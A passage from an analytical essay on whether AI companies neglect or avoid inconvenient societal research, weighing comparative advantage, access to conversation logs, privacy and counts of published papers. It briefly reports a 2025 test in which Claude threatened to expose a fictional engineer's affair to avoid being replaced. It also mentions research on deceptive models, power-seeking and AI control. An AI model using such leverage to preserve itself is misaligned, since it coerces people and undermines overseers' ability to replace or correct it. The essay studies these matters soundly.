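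The evidence about results is stronger. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would. Manufacturer-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

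Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Industry studies were about as well designed on most measures that Cochrane checked, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The choice of question may explain part of the gap. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest and well run but still not show whether a competitor's drug works better, which doctors need to know.

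An AI company could do the same by measuring how much time its chatbot saves but not which skills its users lose. Still, Cochrane's figures concern the results of medical studies, so the ratio of 1.27 can't be used to estimate how many topics AI companies avoid.

Scholars also disagree about how much industry funding changes what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites work on both sides and criticizes the reliance on interviews, since researchers may not notice the influences on them. An AI company has more direct control than a sponsor, because it employs the researchers and can give them other work.

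### The best replies

AI companies have published a good deal of embarrassing research, which their defenders can cite as evidence that they don't hide everything unpleasant. In 2025, Anthropic published a test in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The same year, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

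Of these, the OpenAI figure is the better evidence against avoidance. A result about a fictional engineer gives nobody grounds to sue, and Transformer argues that alarming results can even help a company. In its account, company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own safety research as the reason to trust them. OpenAI's estimate was about real people using a product on sale, and the avoidance argument predicts that a company would keep such a finding to itself. One figure doesn't show what else the company chose not to measure, but it rules out the simplest version of the argument, that companies always avoid inconvenient topics.

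Companies also have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical or family secrets, and a detailed account of how a model fails may help someone misuse the model or help a competitor. Another reason is fear of misrepresentation. In Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta analyst argues against releasing user research, after seeing findings from a famous leak "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

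These are good reasons to remove names from a dataset or delay a paper until engineers have fixed a flaw, but weaker reasons to withhold a summary that identifies nobody. They also don't explain why a company would decline to do a study at all. Good news can be just as misleading, so the fear of misrepresentation applies to it too. If reviewers at OpenAI did hold optimistic claims to a lower standard, confidentiality doesn't explain why.

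The most convincing reply is that people neglect topics for ordinary reasons. *Ecology's inattention to the city* distinguishes strategic ignorance from inadvertent ignorance, which results when researchers choose to study something else. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* points out that research can also go undone because it costs too much or earns nothing.

AI researchers show signs of this kind of neglect. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, on what kept them from research with human participants. Lack of time averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4 and lack of funding 2.3, but damage to their careers averaged only 0.93. Technical researchers valued such research less than social researchers did. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper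 costs under $1,000. Most of these people had no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues similarly found that universities devote only a slightly larger share of their papers than companies do to subjects such as persuasion and medical use.

Lack of money is a much weaker excuse for a leading AI company, since OpenAI's median researcher uses about $300,000 worth of AI agents in six months. Taste is a better explanation, since machine learning researchers tend to think of machine learning questions. But a company chooses whom it hires. If outsiders tell it about a possible harm and it keeps hiring people who find societal questions uninteresting, its lack of interest becomes harder to distinguish from avoidance.

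## The argument that societal research cannot be separated from company data

Whatever a company's reason for leaving a topic alone, outsiders can study it only if they have what the research requires. People who argue that societal research cannot be separated from company data conclude that if a company leaves a question to outsiders but keeps the necessary data to itself, nobody will answer it.

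The argument is stronger for chatbots than for social media, where people post in public and outsiders can see some of what goes wrong. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of children eating laundry detergent pods, a danger TikTok contributed to. Researchers and journalists could see it happening and raise the alarm. If a chatbot gave thousands of people similarly dangerous advice, each would see only their own conversation, and only the company could see the pattern.

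At least one company now accepts much of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that "a handful of labs" hold the data on real use. It adds that their published analyses often address the companies' own questions, that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use, and that neither is enough for independent research.

### The example without the logs

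In the invented example of a company and a university with equal budgets, the university had the comparative advantage in societal research. Now suppose the studies need conversation logs that the company doesn't share. The university can use only surveys and a few volunteers' chat histories, so its output falls from 2 studies to 0.25.

| | If it does only alignment | If it does only societal research | What one societal study costs |
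|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 results | 5 studies | 2 alignment results |
| University with logs | 1 result | 2 studies | 0.5 alignment results |
| University without logs | 1 result | 0.25 studies | 4 alignment results |

The university's researchers are as skilled as before, but the company now has the comparative advantage in societal research. If both split their budgets evenly, they produce 5.5 alignment results and 2.625 studies. If the university does only alignment, the company can produce the same 2.625 studies with 52.5% of its budget, and together they produce 5.75 alignment results. The efficient division is therefore the reverse of the one defenders of specialization recommend. Under their division, the company does only alignment and the university only societal research, and together they produce 10 alignment results and 0.25 studies.

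The university can regain the comparative advantage without perfect data. If it can produce s studies with the budget that would otherwise produce 1 alignment result, it gives up 1/s alignment results per study. The company gives up 2, so the university has the comparative advantage when 1/s is less than 2, or when s is more than 0.5. That is a quarter of what the university could produce with full access, so even fairly limited access might be enough.

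Sharing the logs would let the university produce 1.75 more studies. To produce that many itself, the company would have to spend 35% of its budget and give up 3.5 alignment results. If it can run an access programme for less, sharing is the cheaper way to get the studies.

However, comparative advantage alone is a poor guide to whether a group can study a topic well. Suppose the university also loses most of its computing power and can produce only 0.25 alignment results. Even without the logs, it now gives up 1 alignment result per societal study, so it regains the comparative advantage in societal research although it can still complete only a quarter of a study.

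### What each question needs

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out that the access researchers need depends on what they want to know. Prompting a model is enough to study how it behaves, but other work requires internal documents, and some societal questions can be studied without anything from the companies.

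| Input | Example | Can outsiders do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Public statistics | Has employment fallen in occupations exposed to AI? | Yes |
| Ordinary access to a model | Does a model treat job applicants differently by name? | Yes |
| Conversation logs | How common is a harmful use? | Rarely, and only with the company's help |
| Internal records | Why did a company release a model? | Mostly not |

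Government surveys record who has a job and in which occupation. Suppose that over three years employment falls by 3% in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks and rises by 1% in similar occupations where it can't. The 4-percentage-point gap is an estimate of AI's effect, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently. An economist can check older data to see whether employment in the two groups moved together before chatbots existed. Usage data would help show which occupations really use AI, but the economist could also ask workers.

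For a bias audit, a researcher might write 1,000 job applications, copy each one with only the applicant's name changed, and ask a model which applicants to interview. If it picks 52% of one set and 47% of the other, the names probably made the difference. Anyone with an account can run this test, but an auditor can't easily tell whether a result comes from the model or from something the company added to the product and may remove a month later. Harrington and Vermeulen describe, for example, how image generators from OpenAI and Google added hidden text to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse.

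An audit also can't show how many employers use the model to choose applicants. Nicholas describes the same problem with elections. In 2024, researchers using only ordinary access found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections, such as the wrong polling place for a postcode. Google then stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Whether that helped voters depends on how many people had been asking and how often the answers misled them, and outsiders had no data on either.

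Small samples don't solve the problem when the harm is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses chat histories that 300 people obtained under European data protection law and donated. A random sample of 300 users would have a 64% chance of including no one who showed such signs in a given week. Researchers would need about 67,000 users to expect 100 cases, and even then their estimate would have a relative margin of error of about 20%. A sample of 300 long histories is better suited to studying how people's use changes over time.

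Researchers have even less data on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, but kept only 145 after removing unsuitable role-play and very short conversations. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) had no Character.AI conversations to study. It used Reddit posts and the descriptions that people write when they create a chatbot, and acknowledges that it "cannot report on actual interaction patterns".

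Logs also don't always show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation. Nicholas notes that a request for an email about an unpaid debt could come from a scammer or from someone whose acquaintance owes them money. To learn whether a conversation harmed anyone, researchers would have to interview users or consult medical records, which a chatbot company doesn't normally have. The company may therefore be unable to finish this research alone, which is a reason for it to work with outside researchers.

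Internal records are the hardest for outsiders to get. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2, an early language model, in full, it searched public forums for signs of harmful use and found none, according to Nicholas. An outsider could repeat the search, but would need emails, test results and meeting minutes to learn how much it influenced the decision. The company has these records, so it could find out most easily, but it would be investigating itself. Outsiders usually see such records only after a lawsuit or a leak, as happened with Meta.

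A single topic can require both public data and company data. Public statistics can show that translators are losing work, but only usage data can show in detail which parts of a translation people now give to a chatbot. If a company leaves research on employment to outside economists without sharing its usage data, they can study only the part of the topic that public data and surveys cover.

### The case for opening usage data

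When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Nicholas called the result a "use case information gap". Researchers had found many ways AI could do harm, but they couldn't say which of these harms were happening or how often.

Nicholas argued that policymakers need this information to set priorities. An agency that protects elections has limited staff, so writing guidance about chatbots leaves less time for dealing with faked voices or forged voting records. The guidance is worth writing only if enough voters ask chatbots about elections. Researchers can also find harms in logs that nobody expected, whereas a tester has to think of a harm before testing for it.

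Other industries already share sensitive records. Nicholas points out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to share clinical trial data with researchers, and that utilities have shared data on electricity use without exposing their customers. These precedents are encouraging, but unlike people who join a drug trial, most people who ask a chatbot about a rash don't expect to be taking part in research.

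Harrington and Vermeulen were more concerned with who controls access. A company that chooses the researchers can favour projects that suit its priorities or threaten its business less, so they wanted an independent body to run the programme. They also wanted researchers to keep collecting data from volunteers, even if companies began to share theirs, to check the companies' data. In social media research, independently collected data had proved more accurate and up to date than data from the platforms' research tools.

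Strauss and colleagues propose a system modelled on the disclosure of financial trades. Companies would provide privacy-protected records of what users and systems did, linked to details of the model version involved. University researchers would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Researchers could use the records to examine whether a chatbot designed to hold people's attention pushes them towards extreme content or addictive habits.

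From January 2027, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. But it is unclear whether the rules cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. If they don't, a researcher might get data on people looking up a clinic but not on people telling the chatbot about their illness.

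### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

The most serious objection to sharing logs is privacy. Removing names isn't enough to protect users, because a combination of life events can identify someone. A neighbour might recognize a person who mentions a rare disease, a divorce and a move to a small town. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on volunteers' histories from four countries, does not publish their text for this reason. Nicholas adds that people who fear exposure may stop using AI in ways that help them.

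Some chatbot services have been less careful with conversations than this privacy objection might suggest. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez et al., 2026) examined nine leading services and found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside advertising and tracking firms. This gives some reason to doubt that companies withhold logs from researchers only to protect privacy. But the fact that advertisers have already received some prompts doesn't make it any safer to share logs with researchers.

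Aggregate access answers most of the privacy objection, because researchers never read a conversation, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries without formal privacy guarantees can still leak personal facts. Aggregate access also makes mistakes harder to find and correct, because researchers can't check the results against the conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers have Claude name a problem in every conversation, without letting it answer that there isn't one, the results will overstate how common problems are.

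A company could also use privacy as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Anthropic rules this out in its definition of a privacy harm. If a study found that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners, the company would treat that as a research result.

Trade secrets are a separate concern, because competitors can train models on a chatbot's answers. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who trained a model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. They estimated that it performed about 90% as well as a leading OpenAI model and cost $300 to train. Giving researchers only aggregate data largely removes this risk, since a table of percentages contains none of the chatbot's answers.

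Business customers also have confidential information to protect. When Anthropic gave three outside groups access to aggregate data in 2026, it left out data from customers on its team and enterprise plans and from those who used its API. The precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the workplaces that economists would most want to study.

Giving researchers only aggregate data does little to reduce companies' liability. A table showing that thousands of conversations went badly could help a plaintiff more than any single transcript. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure", because logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks and manipulation. They suggest safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that share data. They compare this to the protection for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions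 and can't be sued by customers for reports made in good faith.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a bank reports on its customers, while an AI company would be handing over evidence about its own product. Protection from lawsuits over sharing data wouldn't help if the company mainly fears lawsuits over harm from its product. A safe harbour that also covered the harm would make companies more willing to share, but it could leave injured users without compensation. Legislators could instead require sharing, though companies might respond by keeping fewer records.

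## What companies and universities publish

Published papers are the first evidence that could distinguish the three positions, because each implies a different pattern of topics. If companies specialize, they should publish most on questions that require their resources, such as frontier models, and leave the questions that outsiders can study just as well. If companies avoid inconvenient topics, they should publish least where a bad result could cost them money, even when they have the resources to study those topics. If societal research depends on company data, universities should publish little on how people use AI, even if their researchers are interested in it.

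Many topics can't be used to distinguish comparative advantage from commercial interest. Alignment research needs frontier models and also makes products easier to sell, so a company would publish on it either way. Topics are more useful when a company has the inputs the research needs but a finding could hurt it, or when it has no special input but could profit from the answer.

### Nine thousand papers from eleven institutions

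The most direct comparison of company and university research comes from Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex contained nothing by Anthropic, so they also copied papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

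To find work on safety and reliability, the study searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI model then checked the rest, kept 1,178 and put each into one of eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Including papers on other topics, the adjusted totals were 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

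About one in six of the companies' papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight university papers. But company safety research concentrates on alignment and testing, which both grew quickly over the period. Policy and the risks of products in use stayed a low priority, and work on bias declined. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias.

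Most testing research doesn't cover products in use. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, and only about 15–35% dealt substantively with deployed systems. The proportion was similar for companies and universities, so companies are not alone in preferring to test before release.

They also searched all the papers for words related to eight high-risk areas. Behaviour, for example, covered persuasion, addictive design and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them). The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many papers the companies would have published if they had covered each area at the universities' rate.

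| Area | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gaps for medicine, misinformation and accuracy are probably too large to be due to chance. The other gaps are small or based on too few papers to be reliable.

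Under the avoidance argument, the most surprising result is that companies published about twice as much on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, as the universities' rate would imply. A company that publishes on this topic admits that its product makes mistakes, and those mistakes can lead to lawsuits. But it can also charge more for a more accurate model, so it has a reason to study the problem despite the embarrassment. This fits the earlier calculation about legal risk, in which a company gains from studying problems that it can fix cheaply.

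Comparative advantage explains reasonably well why companies would leave medicine and misinformation to universities, which have hospitals and political scientists. Companies could also be avoiding these topics, since a company may not want to publish evidence that its chatbot spreads false claims about an election.

Companies and universities hardly differ in what they publish on behaviour, the topic on which critics might most suspect companies of avoidance. The universities had no chatbot to protect and still published only 16 papers on it out of 3,578. Neither group published anything on addiction or on the relationships that people form with chatbots. According to the inseparability position, the universities' lack of conversation logs would explain this. That can't be the whole reason, though, because other researchers have since studied companion chatbots with donated transcripts and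 Reddit posts.

Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers. This counts against a division of labour based on inputs, which would predict that companies study these systems because they build and run them. Companies may keep the work private because a detailed paper could help people get around the filters, but in that case the public record reflects what is safe to publish rather than who can do the research most efficiently.

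These counts have two weaknesses as a measure of societal research. First, the searches include papers that mention a field without studying its risks. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones also counted as safety research, so many of the others may describe new tools. Second, the searches leave out some of the largest societal questions. The list of topics includes hiring but not wages or unemployment, and the database excludes economics papers that discuss "artificial intelligence" without mentioning language models or a similar term.

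### Do universities cover what companies leave?

On these figures, the six universities cover only some of the topics the companies leave. They publish more than the companies on medicine and misinformation, but they don't make up for the companies' lack of papers on addiction, and the two groups together produced five papers on copyright.

The six universities may also be a poor guide to outside researchers in general. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics in AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Universities covered a wider range than companies on average. But MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions are imprecise. These four universities also worked with companies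 the most, and all four are among the six that Strauss and colleagues compared. A sample with more law schools, or with smaller universities in other countries, might have covered more of the missing topics.

Companies can influence a topic even when they publish little on it. Their six papers on behaviour received 581 citations, while the universities' 16 received 198. In medicine, nine company papers received more citations than 53 university papers. Part of the reason may be that people read anything a leading company publishes. A few company papers on a neglected topic could therefore draw many outside researchers to it.

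Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift away from deployed systems to commercial pressure and to concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Concern about existential risk doesn't fit any of the three positions. Someone who believes that a future model could kill billions of people may consider chatbot advertising unimportant without fearing lawsuits or comparing opportunity costs. Strauss and colleagues infer this motive from the history of the companies and their ideas, since they can't determine what anyone believes by counting papers.

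### Which safety topics companies choose

Commercial incentives are easier to see within safety research, where the companies have similar inputs for most topics. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included papers from the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked at one of the companies, and assigned each to one category. They judged how much each topic would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The last column below summarizes their judgments.

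| Topic | Share of papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models later |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Allows models to do higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps satisfy regulators |
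| Power-seeking by AI systems | 4% | Fixes may make models less useful |
| Honesty | 4% | Makes models more reliable |
| Safer alternatives to current methods | 3% | Does little for current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% | Helps prevent damaging leaks |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1% | May invite regulation and lawsuits |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | Limited, since blame for failures is hard to assign |
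| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | Brings little publicity |

A company with a frontier model and machine learning researchers could work on any of these topics, so access to these resources explains little of the difference between 39% and 1%. How useful the research is to companies explains more. Companies developed training with human feedback as a safety method, but it also made chatbots much better at understanding requests. Even within that category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that work now over speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges.

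A company that wanted to avoid inconvenient findings would avoid some alignment research as well as societal research. For example, some researchers build small models that deceive people so that they can study deception safely. Delaney and colleagues point out that such work could give regulators better evidence of danger. They also see a legal risk in it, the same one that could deter a company from studying teenagers' use of chatbots.

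This evidence has limits. Delaney and colleagues both counted the papers and judged the incentives, so they may have found reasons that fit the counts. Honest models would be very valuable to companies, yet research on honesty makes up only 4% of papers, perhaps because some of the methods are still theoretical. Control research was so new that they knew of only one paper explicitly presented as such. They also left out all research on systems already in use, so their figures can't show how companies divide their effort between safety research and research on AI's effects on society.

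Delaney and colleagues concluded that governments and foundations shouldn't spend money on topics that companies will cover anyway. They thought three topics were likely to progress slowly without outside support: models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safer alternatives to current methods. They made an exception for safety evaluations, which they thought outsiders should develop too, however much companies do. Companies have good reasons to do these evaluations, but they may make the tests too easy.

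### Interpretability as a counterexample

Mechanistic interpretability fits the specialization argument poorly. It accounted for 24% of the company papers, although Delaney and colleagues thought that universities might be especially suited to it. Researchers can improve the methods without the largest models, and the work produces the kind of papers that academic careers require. If they are right, a company's advantage over universities is smaller in interpretability than in work that needs a frontier model. Companies that specialized by comparative advantage would then make interpretability one of the first safety topics they left to others.

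Companies have a good reason to do some interpretability research, because they have access to their own models. In one well-known study from 2024, researchers identified where a medium-sized language model stores concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. Research like this requires the model's internal parameters, which companies don't release for their best models. A university can develop a method on a small public model, but only the company can apply it to the model it sells. This advantage doesn't explain why interpretability made up a quarter of the companies' safety papers.

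Commercial exposure doesn't explain why companies study interpretability either. Most customers won't notice progress in it, and its benefits for products are indirect. Companies might even worry that better methods would lead governments to demand that they explain how their models make decisions.

The better explanation may be particular people's interests. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be why. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a company's leaders can steer a large share of research towards a topic even if the company has no comparative advantage in it.

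Outside researchers followed the companies into interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for supervisors had pushed some academic language researchers into the field: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If money and students go to the topics that companies have made fashionable, outside research will come to resemble company research, whereas an efficient division of labour would move academics towards topics that companies neglect.

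Google DeepMind has since announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, as Transformer reported in December 2025. The company may have decided to leave the topic to universities, but it may also have lost faith in the methods or wanted its researchers to work on products. Transformer gives no reason for the decision, so the cutback is at most weak evidence for specialization.

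Some of the forecasts by Delaney and colleagues can now be checked against newer evidence. They expected companies to remain reluctant to study interactions between AI systems. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, found little company research on the safety of AI agents, even though companies were by then selling agents. The forecast that companies would avoid demonstrations of misbehaviour looks weaker, since in 2025 Anthropic published its test in which Claude resorted to blackmail, but Delaney and colleagues had named Anthropic as a likely exception.

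### Comparisons across more companies and universities

Company and academic AI research already focused on different topics before ChatGPT. Klinger and colleagues compared AI preprints with and without company authors and found that company research focused more on language, computer vision, advertising and recommendation systems, while academic research gave more attention to health and to the ethical and legal implications of AI. Companies have both the means and a financial motive to study advertising, because they have data on what people click and earn money when people click more.

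*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison, drawing on about six million peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. Of the 519 companies that published AI research, only 34.5% published anything on responsible AI, defined as work on AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. The 100 leading companies also devoted a smaller share of their AI research to it than the 100 leading universities did. But IBM, Google and Microsoft published it at rates comparable to elite universities, so being a large company with a lot to lose doesn't by itself prevent this research.

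Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at leading AI conferences but stayed at about 20–23% at three conferences on responsible AI. More than 250 companies presented at each of the leading conferences, compared with 33, 28 and six at the three on responsible AI.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared the topics of 391 papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by university researchers. Company papers concentrated on making models explainable, accurate and statistically fair, while university papers dealt more with accountability, human rights and AI's effects on society and the environment. Both groups wrote about privacy. Companies tended to take up certain topics after academics had introduced them. This resembles the economic model in which research starts in universities and moves to firms once it becomes useful.

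The environment is a useful case because companies have better inputs for studying it than outsiders do, but also more exposure. Companies know how much electricity their own data centres use, while outsiders mostly have to estimate it. If inputs decided who studies what, companies should publish more on the subject than universities, but they published less. This finding fits avoidance better than comparative advantage, although it comes from counting words in abstracts, and companies could report their energy use outside peer-reviewed papers.

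Other evidence suggests that the main difference is between academic disciplines. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 papers from three machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. The study found no significant difference between company and university papers in their use of terms about social impact. Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies and universities publish on much the same themes at the leading AI conferences. Machine learning researchers seem to ask similar questions wherever they work, and universities differ from companies partly because they also employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists.

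*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts papers at conferences on machine learning, language technology and ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. These totals combine companies and universities, but about 63% of papers at leading AI conferences had no company author in 2022, so academics probably contributed much of the growth. Research on racial harm remained rare at the four machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears. Only 30 of their 3,307 papers on safety and ethics were about race.

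Safety and ethics researchers also form largely separate communities. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and measured homophily, the tendency to connect with others of the same kind, at 83.1%. A company that recruits mainly from the safety community will therefore produce little research on ethics, even if nobody there discourages it.

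Division of labour also requires companies to use what outsiders produce. Ahmed and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 141,770 AI patents, which cited 1,949 university papers on conventional AI but only 17 on responsible AI. Seventeen is discouragingly few, but the patents only run to 2018, when responsible AI was a young field, and companies can't patent most lessons about ethics. Some companies have instead used such research in internal rules or free software, such as IBM's toolkit for measuring bias.

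### What a paper count leaves out

A change in what companies keep secret can look like a change in what they study. Suppose a company writes 100 papers, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes them all, 20% of its published papers are on safety. If it withholds half of the other papers to keep ideas from competitors, that share rises to 33% (20 of 60), even though its researchers have done the same work. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may have been protecting its competitive position. Companies can also withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to go unpublished, because the findings could help attackers.

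Some published work is missing from the counts too. Ahmed and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which leaves out research that a company posted only on its own website. Strauss and colleagues included research posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but not by Meta, and they excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks at release. Companies discuss the risk of persuasion in system cards, for instance, so they may have studied it more than their papers show. A company's analysis of how millions of people use its chatbot also counts as one paper at most, the same as a minor improvement to a test.

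Delaney and colleagues' search missed Melting Pot 2.0, DeepMind's published set of tests for cooperation among AI systems, because the title contained none of their keywords. Their count of zero for research on interactions between AI systems therefore overstates how neglected the topic is. They had already corrected an earlier version of their study after an error in their code left out relevant papers.

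Joint authorship makes the division between companies and universities less clear. Klinger and colleagues found that 60% of papers with a company author also had a university author. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint work between the two groups they studied, but they looked at only eleven institutions. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports finding no earlier publication analysis devoted to such partnerships.

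Studies of company and university research can count the same paper very differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of how companies practise responsible AI, has five authors from Microsoft Research, three from Carnegie Mellon and one from the University of California, Los Angeles. Strauss and colleagues' method would credit Microsoft with five-ninths of the paper and Carnegie Mellon with a third. Ahmed and colleagues would count it as a company paper when measuring participation in conferences but exclude it when comparing topics, because they used only papers from a single sector for that comparison. The review also shows that some company researchers still work on ethics, so the claim that only academics do seems too strong.

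Joint papers may be the most efficient way to study some topics, since a company can supply data while a university supplies expertise and some independence. Among the 50 most cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences, 25 had a company author, and 19 of those also had an author from outside industry. A simple comparison of company and university papers would miss this cooperation or credit it to one side.

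Paper counts are weakest as evidence of motive. Companies published eight papers on misinformation, but would have published 23 at the universities' rate. They may have left the topic to political scientists, feared bad headlines or employed people who found it dull, and the count would be the same in each case. The count also doesn't show what other work the companies' researchers would have had to give up to write the other 15 papers.

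## Usage and economic research done inside the companies

AI companies study some societal questions themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish research on how people use their chatbots, and Anthropic and OpenAI employ economists who write about jobs and wages. Much of this work appears on company websites, so most counts of research papers leave it out.

The questions that AI companies study themselves can help show why they leave others to outside researchers. A company that was specializing would tend to keep questions that require its own records, while one that was avoiding damaging findings would tend to keep questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it.

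### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Many of these studies rely on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes about 20,000 activities from more than 900 occupations (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026, *Where can AI be used?*). A language model matches each conversation to the task it most resembles. If someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a sales pitch, for example, the model might match the conversation to a task that belongs to sales representatives. The company then counts the conversations for each task, adds up the counts for each occupation and publishes the shares, leaving out or merging groups so small that they might identify someone.

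These figures describe tasks rather than people. A student's question about a rental contract may count as legal work. When Anthropic surveyed its users, managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions matched management tasks. Managers may be more willing to answer surveys, but they probably also use Claude for tasks that O*NET assigns to other occupations.

O*NET's tasks can also be too broad. Cai and colleagues point out that many combine several activities, so it is often hard to tell which part applies. If a task is to write reports and present them to clients, a chatbot that drafts the report has done only part of the task, but the statistics may show AI doing all of it.

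The person and the chatbot may also be doing different work. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an earlier study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot that looked at both kinds of work. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the person is repairing equipment while the chatbot is giving technical support. A forecast about jobs should therefore count this conversation towards support technicians, whose work the chatbot is doing.

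Human readers often disagree about how to label a conversation. When Daepp and Slaughter had two people and a language model sort conversations by purpose, the two people agreed 69.8% of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 73.8% of the time. The model was about as reliable as a second person, but many labels were still disputed.

Mistakes matter most for rare uses. If 1% of conversations concern some topic, and the model finds them all but also wrongly adds 1% of the others, the reported share almost doubles to 1.99%.

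### What the companies have found

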